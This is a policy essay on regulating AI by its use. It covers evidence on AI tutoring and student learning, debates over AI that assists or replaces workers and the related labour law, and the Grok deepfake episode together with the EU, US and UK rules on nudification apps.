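The best-known experiment on AI and learning took place at a large Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports on nearly 1,000 students in about fifty math classes. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

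In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced problems and then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones. Some classes practiced with only their textbooks and notes. Others used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A third group used a chatbot built on the same model but instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes, which teachers had supplied.

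| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each score in the lower two rows is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that row's chatbot. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127 percent, but its users did about the same on the exam as students who had never used AI.

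Practice scores were misleading because they measured the student and the chatbot together. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse on the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch. The message students most often sent to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only about half the time, but its errors explained little of the loss on the exam. If the main cause was overreliance, a more accurate model would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since students would have less reason to check the answers.

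Students with the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those with the hints wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. A school that chose software by practice scores or student surveys would have been satisfied with either product.

The experiment tested students right after they practiced, so it can't show what years of such help would do. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-term effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online math platform. They compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to paste. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent in college, 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school. Fifth graders showed no detectable change.

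Among college students, the odds of a correct answer fell by 25 percent on supervised tests but rose sharply on unsupervised ones. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised results would have thought that students were getting better at math. The age pattern also weakens the case for New York's moratorium, which covers the children who seem to have taken the fewest shortcuts. The city could argue that it wants to act before young children form the habit, but the evidence of harm is stronger for older students.

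### When AI tutoring helped

In a Stanford University review published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found only 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect in a collection of 1,686 papers. Most of the newer studies took place in colleges. AI seemed more likely to help students who used it to understand material than those who had it produce their work, but neither use gave consistent results. Nobody has yet shown whether any gains last.

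Less selective reviews report much better results for AI. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of studies that pool the results of earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

Still, some good trials have found gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which students who used AI improved on an unaided test of English skills and did better on their school's regular exam. The gain on the school exam, 0.21 standard deviations, would lift an average student to about the 58th percentile. In another trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic. Those who used AI knew more about the topic a week later, and the gains lasted better among students who had asked the AI for explanations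 than among those who had it draft their essays.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Students who had help from Google's AI tutor solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for students who had only human tutors. But human tutors reviewed every AI message before a student saw it. Google was also testing its own model, the kind of research that Mamdani distrusts. In *StudentBench* (2026), an hour of AI tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam, raised scores as much as an hour with a human tutor.

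Other trials found a milder version of the Turkish result. At the Technical University of Munich, 452 beginning programmers did better on an exercise with either of two AI tools but learned no more than students without them. In a university course on mathematical proof, an AI tutor raised homework scores but not exam scores, according to *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026).

### The same tool with a different setting

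These results are hard to turn into a rule. Both chatbots in the Turkish experiment used the same model and chat window, and the researchers told both to act as a tutor. A law that sorted products by their model or declared purpose would have treated them alike, although only one harmed learning. The EU's AI law counts exam-scoring software as high-risk but has no matching category for a general chatbot that does a student's homework.

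Students can also change how they use the same AI tool. A filter that blocks or allows whole websites cannot distinguish a student who types "explain why my second step is wrong" from one who types "solve this."

A regulator could require educational chatbots to give hints before answers, but the evidence for such a rule is mixed. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the answer and an explanation scored higher afterward than those who had to work through hints first. In American middle schools, an AI tutor improved results on the material students had practiced only when the software required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A company could turn off that requirement without changing its advertising.

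New York's rule bars teachers from grading with AI, but it also leaves out lesson planning, which may affect students. GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026) cites a study in which teachers who used AI saved nearly six hours a week. But when researchers gave secondary school teachers in Turkey an AI tool, the teachers' students became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the tool. The teachers had mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they revised little.

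### Catching students or testing them

At the press conference in September, a reporter asked what tools could help teachers spot AI writing done at home. New York's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, promised teachers support but did not name any tools.

Many schools have tried AI detectors, which estimate from a text's wording whether a person wrote it. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 percent of these essays to AI, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that year because it was inaccurate. Detectors have since improved. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that the best commercial product they tested almost never flagged longer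 passages by human writers.

Even a small error rate matters at the scale of a school. If 1,000 students each write 20 honest essays a year, an AI detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of them will flag 200 essays. A plagiarism checker can show the teacher the source that a student copied, but a detector gives only a probability, and an innocent student can offer little in reply except notes and early drafts. A flag might justify asking the student to talk through the essay, but it is not enough evidence for a punishment.

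Supervised exams avoid these accusations. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a study of university courses, suggests returning to in-person exams in courses that mainly test memorized facts. For unsupervised work, it recommends that teachers assume students will use AI.

An exam can show that a student has not learned something, but it does not replace the practice the student missed. The exams in Turkey counted toward students' grades, and students still relied on the plain chatbot, probably because they did not realize they were learning less. Short supervised tests every week or two would help them notice sooner, but these tests take time away from teaching and cannot replace a long research paper.

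### Rules for what schools buy

New York is also trying a more selective approach. It will review every technology product in its schools, consider evidence of each product's effect on instruction, and bar any that is not "mission-critical to learning." This benefit test covers only products the city buys. The city should ask vendors for results from tests that students took without AI, because Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoy AI tools that do not improve their learning.

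*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes small, quick randomized trials run by practitioners, in response to the usual objection that software changes faster than anyone can study it. Its example is an AI tutor for British school science. New York could run similar trials this year. Because it limits the pilots to five classes per high school, it could choose those classes by lottery from the ones that volunteer and compare their exam results with those of the volunteer classes not chosen. The moratorium will be harder to evaluate, because every younger student lost access at once.

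Supporters of the bans hope the bans will also improve the products. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the most problematic features. New York and Los Angeles together have well over a million students, so vendors have a strong reason to make versions that meet the two cities' standards.

### Home access and preparation for work

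If schools ban AI, students' access and supervision depend on what they have at home. One student may have a paid subscription and a parent who makes sure she does her own thinking, while another has a free chatbot on a phone and no supervision. In the Turkish experiment, a teacher and a staff member were in every class to keep students from opening other websites, and few homes can supervise students that closely.

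Researchers know little about whether AI widens or narrows the gap between richer and poorer students. Both Turkish chatbots narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but it returned on the exam, so access alone probably does not help disadvantaged students much. Schools can offer them a well-designed tutor and an adult who watches how they use it. A total ban removes that option for the students least likely to get it elsewhere.

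Critics also worry about preparation for work. Ross (2026) argues in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future* that teaching students when to use AI may matter more than restricting it, since schools cannot control what happens at home. Julie Samuels, who runs the technology industry group Tech:NYC, wants the city to let high school students use career-related AI tools for more than one hour a week. The group's members would gain from that, but the argument has some support. In a trial with 179 American undergraduates, those who were better at prompting AI and checking its output learned the most from it.

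But checking an answer also requires knowledge of the subject. Bastani and colleagues compare students to airline pilots, whom American regulators advised to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. Whatever a nine-year-old learns about chatbots today will probably be out of date before she applies for a job, but she will still need to read well and do arithmetic. This is a better argument for New York's moratorium, which ends at eighth grade, than for the one in Los Angeles, because a 17-year-old there may be months away from a job that involves AI and cannot practice with it on a school computer.

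## AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them

When AI makes paid work faster or better, customers or patients usually benefit. Workers may not, because the same gain in output can make their jobs easier or make some of those jobs unnecessary. Some economists and policy researchers therefore want governments to favor uses of AI that make workers more capable over uses that replace them.

### The case for "pro-worker" AI

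The best-known version of this proposal is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026). They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their account, employers pay well for expertise that is necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a guard within three days.

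They divide new technologies into five types, most of which they illustrate with the work of electricians.

| What the technology does | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their current tasks | An electric cable stripper | Up or down, depending on how far prices fall | Unclear |
| Improves existing machines | A faster cable stripper | Up or down, for the same reason | Unclear |
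| Automates tasks | A robot that installs cable | Down | No |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks, which electricians had to learn to install | Up | Yes |
| Lets less expert workers do expert tasks | A blood oxygen meter that replaces a laboratory test | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Unclear |

Machines have taken over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, and Acemoglu and colleagues think new tasks are the main reason people still have work. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work does not always go to the people who lost the old work. After 1980, automation mostly eliminated factory and office jobs, while many of the new jobs were in professional, technical and managerial occupations that often require more education.

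The economists argue that companies invest too little in pro-worker AI. A company whose skilled workers can demand high wages may automate their jobs to weaken their bargaining power, even if doing so lowers its productivity. The US also taxes companies more heavily for hiring people than for buying software. Meanwhile, leading AI developers are trying to build machines that outperform people at everything.

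Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine remedies. Since American governments pay for much of the country's health care and most of its schooling, they could buy tools designed to support nurses and teachers. The tax code could treat labor and software alike. Workers could have more say in how employers use AI, and more control over whether employers use their expertise to train it.

The proposal assumes that AI cannot yet do most expert work alone. The economists argue that an automated system has to be almost flawless, while an AI adviser can be useful even if it makes mistakes. That assumption is becoming less true of some jobs. METR found in November 2026 that public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, though only about half the time. Programmers who can quickly check the results may still be valuable, but a company may need fewer of them.

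In the Institute for Public Policy Research's *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) argue that European governments have focused on expanding their AI industries without deciding what they want from them. The institute found that 85 percent of AI applications aimed at general improvements to business processes, and only 15 percent at a specific problem in a specific sector. In health care, far more AI companies worked on clinical applications than on prevention.

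Powell and Jung want governments to pay for results, such as fewer hospital admissions, instead of buying software licenses. They would place engineers in schools and hospitals to find out what the staff need. They would also change taxes and subsidies to reward companies for making workers more productive instead of automating their jobs, which requires officials to tell the two apart.

### A support assistant that helped beginners most

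*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study of AI in the workplace, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents could edit or ignore them. Some agents got it months before others, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting.

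Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their work declined slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that such software can disrupt the work of top performers.

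The study also found that customers were more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often. When the system failed, agents who had used it kept some of their extra speed, which suggests they had learned from it, unlike the Turkish students who relied on a plain chatbot. But the researchers could not observe wages, the company's overall demand for labor, or the skills of the people it hired, so the study can't show whether the agents received any of the gain or whether the company later needed fewer of them.

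This assistant is not clearly pro-worker by Acemoglu and colleagues' definition. It brought beginners closer to the level of experts, which makes the experts' skills less scarce. The developers had also trained it on past conversations, including those of the best agents, and it passed those agents' methods on to their colleagues.

The economist Gans, in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, considers this a flaw in the definition. Schools also give many people skills that only a few used to have. People who could already read lost an advantage when most others learned, but nobody concludes that universal education is bad for workers. Gans also thinks the three economists never clearly identify what the market gets wrong.

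The first objection is persuasive, although Acemoglu and colleagues say only that such technologies have mixed effects on workers, and they accept that a technology can be good for society without being pro-worker. The second is less fair, because a company that automates to reduce its workers' bargaining power, even though this lowers total output, is a clear case of market failure. Such companies are hard to identify, because an employer that automates for this reason can buy the same software as one that wants to improve its service.

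### Ten people doing the work of twelve

Suppose a call center employs twelve agents who each answer 20 questions a day, or 240 in total. If an AI assistant lets each agent answer 24, ten can do the work of twelve. This 20 percent gain is a little larger than the one in the study. With a 15 percent gain, the center would need about 10.4 agents.

Whether the other two keep their jobs depends partly on demand. If wages are the center's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, the price of an answer falls by a sixth. The companies that pay the center to answer their customers' questions may then buy more answers. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise for each 1 percent fall in price. The center needs 12 × 1.2^(e − 1) agents, where e is the elasticity.

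| Elasticity of demand | Questions per day | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clients buy no more) | 240 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 263 | 11 |
| 1 | 288 | 12 |
| 2 | 346 | 14 |

If the center keeps its old prices, clients have no new reason to buy more, so it needs only ten agents. This may be common. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms, 31 percent of those using generative AI said it had already made them more productive (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Over the next three years, firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, but no significant fall in their own selling prices.

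Even if demand does not change, the employer also has a choice. It could dismiss two agents, or wait until two leave and not replace them. It could keep all twelve and let them spend more time on each question. Or it could cut everyone's 40-hour week to 33 hours and 20 minutes at the same pay and still answer 240 questions a day.

The software is the same in every case, so an official who inspected it could not tell whether it would assist the agents or replace two of them. Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared two real products. Empowerment Companion is meant to make cleaners more independent by guiding them through their tasks and checking the results. Amazon's Flex app manages delivery drivers and can end their access to work. The economists suspect that the two products use similar technology and differ because the companies want different things from it.

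A subsidy for "assistive" AI would therefore be easy to abuse. The call center could collect the subsidy for buying the assistant and dismiss two agents the following month. If the government paid only while the center kept all twelve agents, it would be regulating the employer's staffing decisions, and how the software was classified would no longer matter.

### What has happened to jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest American study of AI and jobs this year, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at the companies in the study grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI.

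Young workers did much worse. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, and rose by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Young people who already had jobs were no more likely to leave or lose them than before, so the gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people.

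The study also tested the distinction between assisting and replacing workers. It used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, sorted by whether they handed the model a task or worked on it with the model. Employment of young people fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but there was no similar decline in occupations where they mostly worked with the model. People in both groups of occupations used Claude, so the difference came from how they used it.

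The researchers warn that these patterns do not prove that AI caused the decline. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT's release, especially during the pandemic. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations also shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had gone to college. That could mean graduates faced a weak job market for other reasons, or that AI affects graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

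French researchers Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, they report that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Fewer permanent contracts were also ending, which leaves employers with fewer vacancies to fill.

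A more skeptical study by Statistics Canada, covered in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), found that young Canadians had more trouble finding work, but not necessarily because of AI. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a wider slowdown. This does not rule out a smaller additional effect from AI.

Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable too. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, finds that companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. It concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. Still, the evidence from the United States and France makes it plausible that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, and employers can reduce hiring without dismissing anyone.

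### Rules on dismissal and monitoring

Some laws regulate an employer's decisions, whatever software the employer uses. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them, such as a dismissal. The law makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorize. An employer can try to evade such a rule by asking someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against Uber over drivers the company had removed from its app, finding that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic.

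A 2024 EU directive is stricter about platform work, such as driving or delivering food through an app. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms also may not process data about workers' private conversations or emotional state, or collect data while workers are off duty. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. The directive does not cover an ordinary call center, which must follow the general data protection rule and the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work. The AI Act's delayed high-risk duties will also cover software that monitors or dismisses employees.

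California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that October. The state's privacy regulations offer narrower protection. From January 2027, covered companies must notify workers before using software in place of human judgment for major employment decisions, and generally let them opt out or appeal to a person.

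Other rules limit how hard an employer can push its workers. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how Teleperformance, a call center company, used cameras in Colombian employees' homes and software that could report them for eating at their desks. They also cite reporting that warehouse workers skipped bathroom breaks to keep their jobs. Since 2022, California has prohibited warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking their legal breaks or using the bathroom. The law applies whether an AI system or a supervisor sets the quota, and an inspector can enforce it without knowing how the quota was set.

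### Chinese rulings on replacement by AI

Chinese law lets an employer dismiss someone if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Several companies have argued that AI is such a change. In a case that Beijing officials published in December 2025, a company had dismissed a map data collector after automating the work. Labor arbitrators ruled the dismissal illegal. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not transfer the ordinary risks of business to its employee.

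A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case made public in spring 2026. AI could do a quality checker's work, so his company tried to move him to a job that paid 40 percent less, and dismissed him when he refused. The court did not accept AI as a sufficient reason for the dismissal, or the new job as a reasonable offer.

These rulings make replacement more expensive but do not prohibit it. A worker with ten years' service is normally entitled to ten months' pay after a lawful dismissal of this kind and twenty after an unlawful one, subject to a cap for high earners. The rulings do not bind other courts, though officials publish such cases as guidance. Chinese law also lets a company cite major technological change as grounds for cutting at least 20 jobs or a tenth of its workforce, if it first tries to change people's contracts and consults the staff.

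The rulings also protect only people who already have jobs, whereas the main change so far in the United States and France is that employers are hiring fewer young people. Strong protection against dismissal might make the problem worse, because a company that expects AI to take over a job in two years has more reason not to hire anyone for it now.

### Work reserved for licensed people

Licensing laws limit who may do certain work, and some states are extending them to AI. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred AI systems from using the title of nurse. This prevents deception, but a hospital can still give part of a nurse's work to an AI system under another name. California's new law on clinical AI, AB 1979, goes further by restricting the work itself.

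California also limits the number of patients per nurse, to five on an ordinary medical or surgical ward. If AI software halves the time that nurses spend on paperwork, a hospital already at the limit cannot give each nurse seven patients, so the nurses can spend the saved time with their patients. A staffing rule therefore ensures that a tool assists workers by preventing the employer from cutting staff, and no one has to classify the software.

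Reserving work for professionals does not always benefit patients, however. Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen licensing rules so that, for example, a nurse practitioner with good AI tools could do some of a doctor's work. They cite research that licensing generally raises prices and has, at best, mixed effects on quality. Requiring a nurse to approve an AI system's advice may prevent a dangerous error, but it could also leave patients without advice in a town with no nurse on duty at night. Before reserving a task for people, a legislature should ask for evidence that human involvement improves the result.

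### Cheaper services and who receives the gains

Many economists would object that rules against labor-saving AI keep useful things expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this. Measuring blood sugar once required an expert, and people with diabetes can now do it themselves. Ride-hailing apps were bad for established taxi drivers, and drivers' average earnings fell from 67 percent of the American average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. But passengers got more convenient service, and many people found work they evidently preferred to their other options.

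Cheaper services can matter most to people who go without them. If AI reduced the price of a lawyer's letter from $300 to $20, a tenant who couldn't afford one before might use it to get a deposit back. A rule that protected the lawyer's fee would leave that tenant worse off, and nobody would count the tenant among the people it harmed.

This argument depends on companies passing on their savings, which most of the French firms do not seem to expect to do. Suppose the call center no longer needs two agents, who each cost it $40,000 a year. It could use the $80,000 it saves to give the other ten agents a raise of $8,000 each, cut the bills of 80,000 customers by a dollar each, or pay its owners. In each case, the two agents lose their whole income. Losing a job also tends to damage people's health and families, and to lower their life satisfaction by more than the lost income would explain.

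Workers do not necessarily benefit when AI assists them, either. Powell and Jung cite evidence that work can become more intense while the gains go to others. They suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies through public funds and pay some of the returns to citizens, especially those most likely to lose their jobs. But they cite evidence that people prefer policies that keep them employed to ones that only replace their income.

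Governments can often share the gains without blocking the technology. One year of the call center's savings would fund severance pay to cover both agents' wages while they looked for other work, and the center would keep the savings in later years. Taxing labor and software equally would remove a tax incentive to automate without requiring officials to decide which programs assist workers. Severance pay doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job. A subsidy for each young person a company hires and trains could help them, although some of the money would go to companies that would have hired them anyway.

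## Apps that make fake nude images

Almost nobody defends apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude without that person's consent, whereas people who defend AI tutors or workplace assistants can usually name someone who benefits from them. Thorn, an American child safety organization, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said they had been the victim of such an image. Lawmakers broadly agree that this use is harmful, so it shows how well use-based rules can be enforced when there is little dispute about their aim.

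### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025 the social network X began letting people edit photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) gives a broader estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. The center examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. It estimated that 3 million were sexualized, including 23,000 of children.

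The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The center also counted images of people in swimwear, and did not separate edited photographs of real people from images generated entirely by Grok. The number of victims is therefore unknown, but even a small share of the 3 million would be many people.

X announced on January 9 that only paying users could edit images, though others could still do so. On January 14 xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (Muvija M, 2026). That one decision applied to every user, which prosecutions could not have achieved. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content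 still on xAI's platform.

Indonesia and Malaysia reacted fastest, blocking Grok around January 10. They restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. Regulators elsewhere opened investigations that have taken much longer. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, began a formal case against X on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October, with no provisional finding. By then, Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

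The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item." The Commission had not announced a decision by early December. Data protection authorities in the EU and Britain opened their own cases, as iKNOW Politics and CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* describe.

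Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or should have enforced the ones it had. The criticism is fair for X, because the Commission already had the power to act. But the strongest duties in the Digital Services Act apply only to the largest platforms, and *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of this harm takes place on small sites, many of them offshore.

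### Three laws that bind different people

The Grok episode gave European lawmakers a reason to act quickly. By early February, Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the governments supporting a ban (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes*). The ban that followed differs from American and British law mainly in whom it applies to.

| | EU ban | US Take It Down Act | UK tool offense |
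|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey it | Companies that supply AI systems, and organizations that use them to make such images | People who publish the images, and platforms that host them | Anyone who creates or supplies a tool for making them |
| General image tools | Covered if they foreseeably make such images and lack adequate safeguards | Not covered | Probably not covered, because the offense concerns tools designed for this purpose |
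| Status | Applies since December 2, 2026 | Criminal rules apply since May 2025, the removal duty since May 2026 | Parliament passed it in 2026 |

The EU's ban is the ninth on the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids anyone to supply or use an AI system that makes realistic material showing an "identifiable natural person's intimate parts" or showing such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities." The ban does not apply if the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent." A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

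A supplier violates the ban if its system is intended to make such images. The supplier of a general image tool also violates it if the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The regulation's preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, and responding to reports of abuse as safeguards. The safeguards must match best current practice and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

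A general tool therefore does not become illegal the first time someone tricks it, but its supplier must respond when people report the trick. It is unclear how many failures are too many. Köver notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that people can get around even OpenAI's and Google's filters. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

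Almost everyone supports this ban, but it still needs exceptions. It does not apply to medical imaging, cartoons, or virtual try-on apps that do not expose the shopper's body. It also excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if no intimate parts are visible. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in more than half of the images. The ban would probably still allow AI systems to make many of the bikini pictures that humiliated women in January.

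The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, applies after someone has made the image. Anyone who knowingly publishes a realistic fake faces up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. Civil liberties groups warned that the deadline would push platforms to delete lawful pictures without checking them, since the act has no penalty for false requests.

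The act does not prohibit making the image or selling the app. It also relies on the victim to find and report the image, and by then classmates or coworkers may have saved it. Shultz and colleagues note that Britain now also has a 48-hour rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline.

Britain made sharing fake nude images a crime in 2024. Since February 2026, it has also been a crime to create one of an adult or ask someone else to. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the law to tools, making it an offense to create or supply one designed to produce such images. That wording covers a site that advertises undressing, but probably not Grok, which people also use for other tasks, such as summarizing the news. Ofcom can still pursue X under its online safety rules, because they apply to AI images that users share on a social network as they do to any other post.

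### The first day of the EU ban

On December 2, the day the EU's ban took effect, Mantzarlis checked the ten most visited nudification sites and could still reach nine of them from Germany and Italy (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

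Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman or man who does not exist, to avoid harming anyone. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. The sites' main safeguard was to ask users to tick a box or accept a warning about consent. The test cannot prove that a site broke the ban, because the ban protects only identifiable people. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need to see how the sites process photographs, or to test them with pictures that real people have donated for the purpose.

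Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament who has been the target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras." One day is too short to judge an enforcement agency, but the sites' operators had known about the ban since July, and some regulators had not prepared for it despite having time to do so.

According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), national authorities are the main enforcers. Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, and Ireland's AI office is five months old. On the day the ban began, the Austrian Green party complained that Austria had not yet named an authority (Grüne, 2026). The Commission's AI Office is responsible for Grok instead, because the same corporate group develops the chatbot and its model, and because Grok is built into a very large platform.

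### App stores, advertising and payments

A regulator in Vienna or Dublin may be unable to identify or fine the owner of an offshore website. But the owner still needs customers, card payments and a host, so the regulator can try to restrict access to those. On December 2 the Commission formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026). Its questions include how the companies prevent users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026) reports.

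App stores should be the easiest place to enforce a rule, because Apple and Google review apps before listing them and both ban sexual content of this kind. But in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. People had downloaded them more than 700 million times, but many were general photo editors or face-swapping tools, so that number overstates the demand for fake nudes. Apple removed 28 apps after the group contacted it, then readmitted two when their developers submitted new versions. Google suspended some apps in its own store.

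The two apps that returned may have been fixed, but a store can't easily tell, because an app that offers to change a person's clothes looks the same to a reviewer whether or not it also removes them. The watchdog group found the problem by testing the apps with AI-generated pictures, which the stores could have done themselves.

Advertising has proved just as hard to police. Mantzarlis counted more than 8,000 ads for a single nudification service, Crush AI, on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of 2025. About 90 percent of the service's traffic came from Facebook and Instagram, so Meta was in a good position to cut it off. Meta sued the company behind Crush AI in Hong Kong that June, saying the company had repeatedly evaded ad review. In December 2026 Mantzarlis still found ads on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten leading sites.

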